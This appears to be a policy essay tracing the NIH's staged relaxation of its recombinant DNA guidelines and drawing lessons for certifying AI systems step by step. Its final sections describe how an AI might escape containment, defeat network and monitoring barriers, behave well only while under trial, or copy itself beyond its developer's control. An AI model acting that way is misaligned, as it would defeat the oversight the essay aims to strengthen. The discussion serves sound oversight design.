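The letter asked scientists to wait until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or until they had adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under containment. They knew little more about the hazards than they had seven months earlier, so they were relying on the second condition. An AI ban with a similar second condition could end once developers had a convincing way to confine a system, even if nobody knew whether the system was dangerous.

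In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines that were based on the Asilomar recommendations but stricter. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes two kinds of barrier that researchers had to combine.

Physical containment had four levels. P1 was an ordinary microbiology laboratory where staff followed good laboratory practice. P2 added safety cabinets and limited access, and P3 added inward airflow. P4 was an isolated facility where scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets.

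Biological containment had three levels, which depended on the bacterium used. EK1 required K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the gut. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain so that the inserted DNA had at most a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm this.

The guidelines banned some experiments at any level of containment. Researchers could not clone genes for the most potent toxins, use DNA from the more dangerous microbes, or release an altered organism outdoors. They needed special permission to grow more than ten litres of bacteria known to make harmful products.

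### One experiment from 1976 to 1982

In a "shotgun" experiment, researchers cut up all of an animal's DNA and insert the pieces into bacteria without knowing what each piece does. The NIH worried most about DNA from humans and other primates, which might contain hidden viruses or genes that would work in the human body. The table shows what the rules required for putting such DNA into K-12.

| Guidelines in force from | Containment required |
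|---|---|
| July 1976 | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| January 1979 | P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1 |
| January 1980 | P1 with EK1, and notice to a local safety committee |
| July 1981 | None: exempt |

At first this was close to a ban, because nobody had an approved EK3 strain and few P4 laboratories existed. Five years later the experiment was exempt. About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), so exempting that strain freed most of the field from the guidelines. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) still lists most cloning in K-12 as exempt, although the guidelines remain mandatory for institutions that receive NIH money for recombinant DNA research.

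### How the NIH decided

The 1976 guidelines called for a review at least once a year but included no procedure for changing them. Fredrickson, who was the NIH's director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they clearly needed revision within six months but stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. The agency's advisory committee began a revision in January 1977. The revision then went through two public hearings, a lawsuit, 170 letters of comment and a long review by the NIH's parent department before it took effect in January 1979.

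The revised guidelines included a procedure for changing them, which Talbot describes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Anyone could propose a change. The NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before the committee met, and the committee discussed it in public and voted. The director, or from June 1981 the head of one of the NIH's institutes, then made the final decision and published it. The NIH changed the guidelines about every three months under this procedure.

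The committee had started with 14 scientists and soon added two other members. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for the NIH, had it enlarged to 25 members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Paul Berg and other scientists protested because they feared laypeople would not understand the science, according to the National Library of Medicine.

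The experience of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggests that this fear was exaggerated. In 1976 the city council suspended P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT for six months while a board of residents studied it. The board's seven members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none had known anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH's rules with a few additions, and the council agreed.

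### The evidence behind the changes

In June 1977 experts on bacteria and infection met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become dangerous. Researchers had deliberately given it genes from disease-causing bacteria without producing a strain that caused disease. The experts concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. Some participants objected that the published summary said too little about whether K-12 could pass foreign DNA to hardier bacteria in the gut.

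Much of this knowledge was available before 1976, but Fredrickson admits that the molecular biologists who drafted the guidelines had not consulted enough infection specialists. A panel can therefore be too cautious because it lacks the right expertise, even if no interest group controls it.

The second main piece of evidence was a worst-case test using polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents. The test was sensitive because polyoma infects mice so easily that even a tiny amount produces antibodies. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues put the virus's complete DNA into weakened K-12 in a P4 laboratory, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection.

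They reported in 1979 that live bacteria carrying one copy of the viral DNA infected no mice. Some preparations with two copies joined end to end did infect mice when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon replied in *Nature* that even these few infections showed that viral DNA could spread in a new way. This was a fair reason to keep some precautions for work with viruses, but a weak reason to treat ordinary cloning as dangerous.

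These results came too late for the first revision, though they supported the later ones. The 1974 letter had called for a programme of experiments to measure the hazards, but the NIH did not publish a plan for one until 1979. Opponents sued in May 1977 to stop the polyoma study, and the government did not win until the following March. In his memoir, Fredrickson complains that the Asilomar rules "hobbled determination of the actual risks". The American rider on embryo research likewise makes it harder for the FDA to assess risks.

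### The plan to make the rules voluntary

In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group opposed this, but the committee published a version of the plan in December. Susan Gottesman, who chaired the working group, offered an alternative that simplified the rules but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. According to Johnson, the committee chose her version in February 1982 by 17 votes to 3, and the NIH adopted it in April.

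Because the rules stayed mandatory, the NIH could still penalise people who broke them. In 1980 Martin Cline, a scientist in California, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients abroad without authorisation. After an investigation, the NIH restricted his grants, which it could not have done under a voluntary code.

### A model, or scientists regulating themselves?

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, defends the process in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He estimates that it delayed research by two or three years at most, and thinks this caution was reasonable given what scientists knew in 1975. By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones, and no one had demonstrated a hazard. The restrictions were loosest where scientists had the most evidence, as they should be under a good exit procedure.

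Critics object that the scientists whose work was restricted ran the process. The organisers of Asilomar invited mostly fellow biologists and kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. The NIH funded the research it regulated. Some scientists also stood to profit, including Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter and two years later co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies.

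The narrow agenda had lasting effects. In 1981 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported complaints from Protestant, Jewish and Catholic leaders that no government body was addressing "the fundamental ethical questions" of genetic engineering. In June 1982 the NIH committee declined to ban the use of recombinant DNA to develop weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union was secretly violating, already covered it.

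The critics are right about the agenda, but their complaint is less convincing when applied to the safety findings. Infection specialists with no stake in gene cloning supported relaxing the rules, and decades of experience have shown they were right. This is still weak evidence for letting scientists police themselves, because the same committee might have relaxed the rules just as readily if the hazard had been real but slow to appear.

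### Pausing and resuming risky virus research

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals through the air, including research like the disputed bird flu studies. This pause had a different kind of exit criterion: it would last until the government had a policy for overseeing such research.

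The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department introduced a framework for reviewing risky proposals before funding them. As with the Sanders-Casar pause on AI, lifting it required a working procedure but no evidence that the experiments had become safer. The framework could stop a bad project only if a funding agency referred it, and the department reviewed just three projects in the first four years.

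In May 2025 President Trump cut off federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in countries such as China and Iran, and ordered agencies to suspend other such funding until they had a new policy. The NIH suspended dozens of projects that July. Officials missed the order's 120-day deadline for writing the policy.

This case shows that a government can reimpose a restriction quickly when it controls the funding. But the order followed years of political argument over whether covid-19 came from a laboratory, and no new experiment had changed the estimated risk. A law on AI could list the events that would restore a restriction, such as an AI escaping containment or interfering with monitoring, so that restoring it would depend less on who was in office. The government would also need legal power over companies, because leading AI developers don't depend on federal grants as biologists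 do.

### A staged design for AI

A certifier could relax an AI ban in similar steps. It might first let a developer run ten copies of one system on an isolated network for six months, with people checking the results before anyone used them. If that went well, the certifier could give the system access to a few customers, and later to more customers and tools. With each permission, it would specify the number of copies and what they may do, as the NIH specified the bacterium, the source of the DNA and sometimes the volume.

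Suppose a flaw causes one serious incident for every 2,000 days a single copy runs. Ten copies running for 180 days would have about a 59% chance of revealing it, and thirty copies about 93%. If the developer went straight to 10,000 copies, the flaw would cause about five incidents a day. A small trial can miss the flaw, but the next stage, with 100 copies, would almost certainly reveal it before the system was widely used.

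Before each stage, the certifier should decide what to measure and what result would justify moving to the next stage. Permission should lapse at the end of a stage unless the certifier renews it, so that expansion stops if the certifier is deadlocked. The certifier also needs to be able to shut the copies down, so the developer could not publish the system's files at any stage.

The NIH never had to restore the restrictions it had relaxed on ordinary cloning, so this case doesn't show whether it could have restored them in time. It might have been impossible to recall a dangerous microbe that had already spread, just as it might be impossible to recall an AI system that has copied itself outside its developer's control.

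### When a small step says little about the next one

Evidence from one cloning experiment was useful for the next because both used K-12. The NIH exempted only K-12 and a few other well-studied hosts. It treated outdoor release as a separate question, because experiments with a weakened strain in a closed laboratory provide little evidence about bacteria designed to live on crops. In 1983 the committee approved a field test of bacteria meant to protect plants from frost, but a federal judge stopped it because the NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. Scientists did not conduct such a test until 1987.

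A more capable AI system is more like a new organism than another experiment with E. coli K-12. A system that cannot find flaws in software may stay on an isolated network for years because it has no way out, while its successor may find one in an afternoon. The first system's good record would then reflect its limited abilities and would not show that the network could contain its successor.

Containment is also less reliable for AI because the barriers can fail together. The NIH combined physical and biological containment so that one would work if the other failed. If a bacterium had a one in 1,000 chance of escaping the laboratory and its foreign DNA had a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside, the combined chance would be one in 100 billion. An AI system good at finding software flaws might get past both the network barrier and the monitoring program. It might also recognise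 that it was in a trial and behave well until it had more freedom.

Smaller increases in capability would help if warning signs appear before a system becomes uncontrollable. If the law eased the ban by raising a limit on training computation from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, it could do so in three tenfold increases or about ten doublings. With six months of testing after each increase, the tenfold increases would take 18 months and the doublings about five years. The slower schedule reduces the size of each surprise, but it forgoes more benefits and gives other countries more time to get ahead. It also doesn't guarantee a warning, since computation is only a rough guide to what a system can do.

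The certifier should therefore require new evidence whenever a system becomes substantially more capable, even if its predecessor had a perfect record. The polyoma study suggests one test. Before each step, specialists could train a copy of the new system to try to escape or to disable its monitoring, and give it every advantage inside a secure facility with no outside connections. If the copy succeeded, the next step would have to wait for better containment. If it failed, the certifier would still have to consider whether the specialists had brought out all of the system's abilities.
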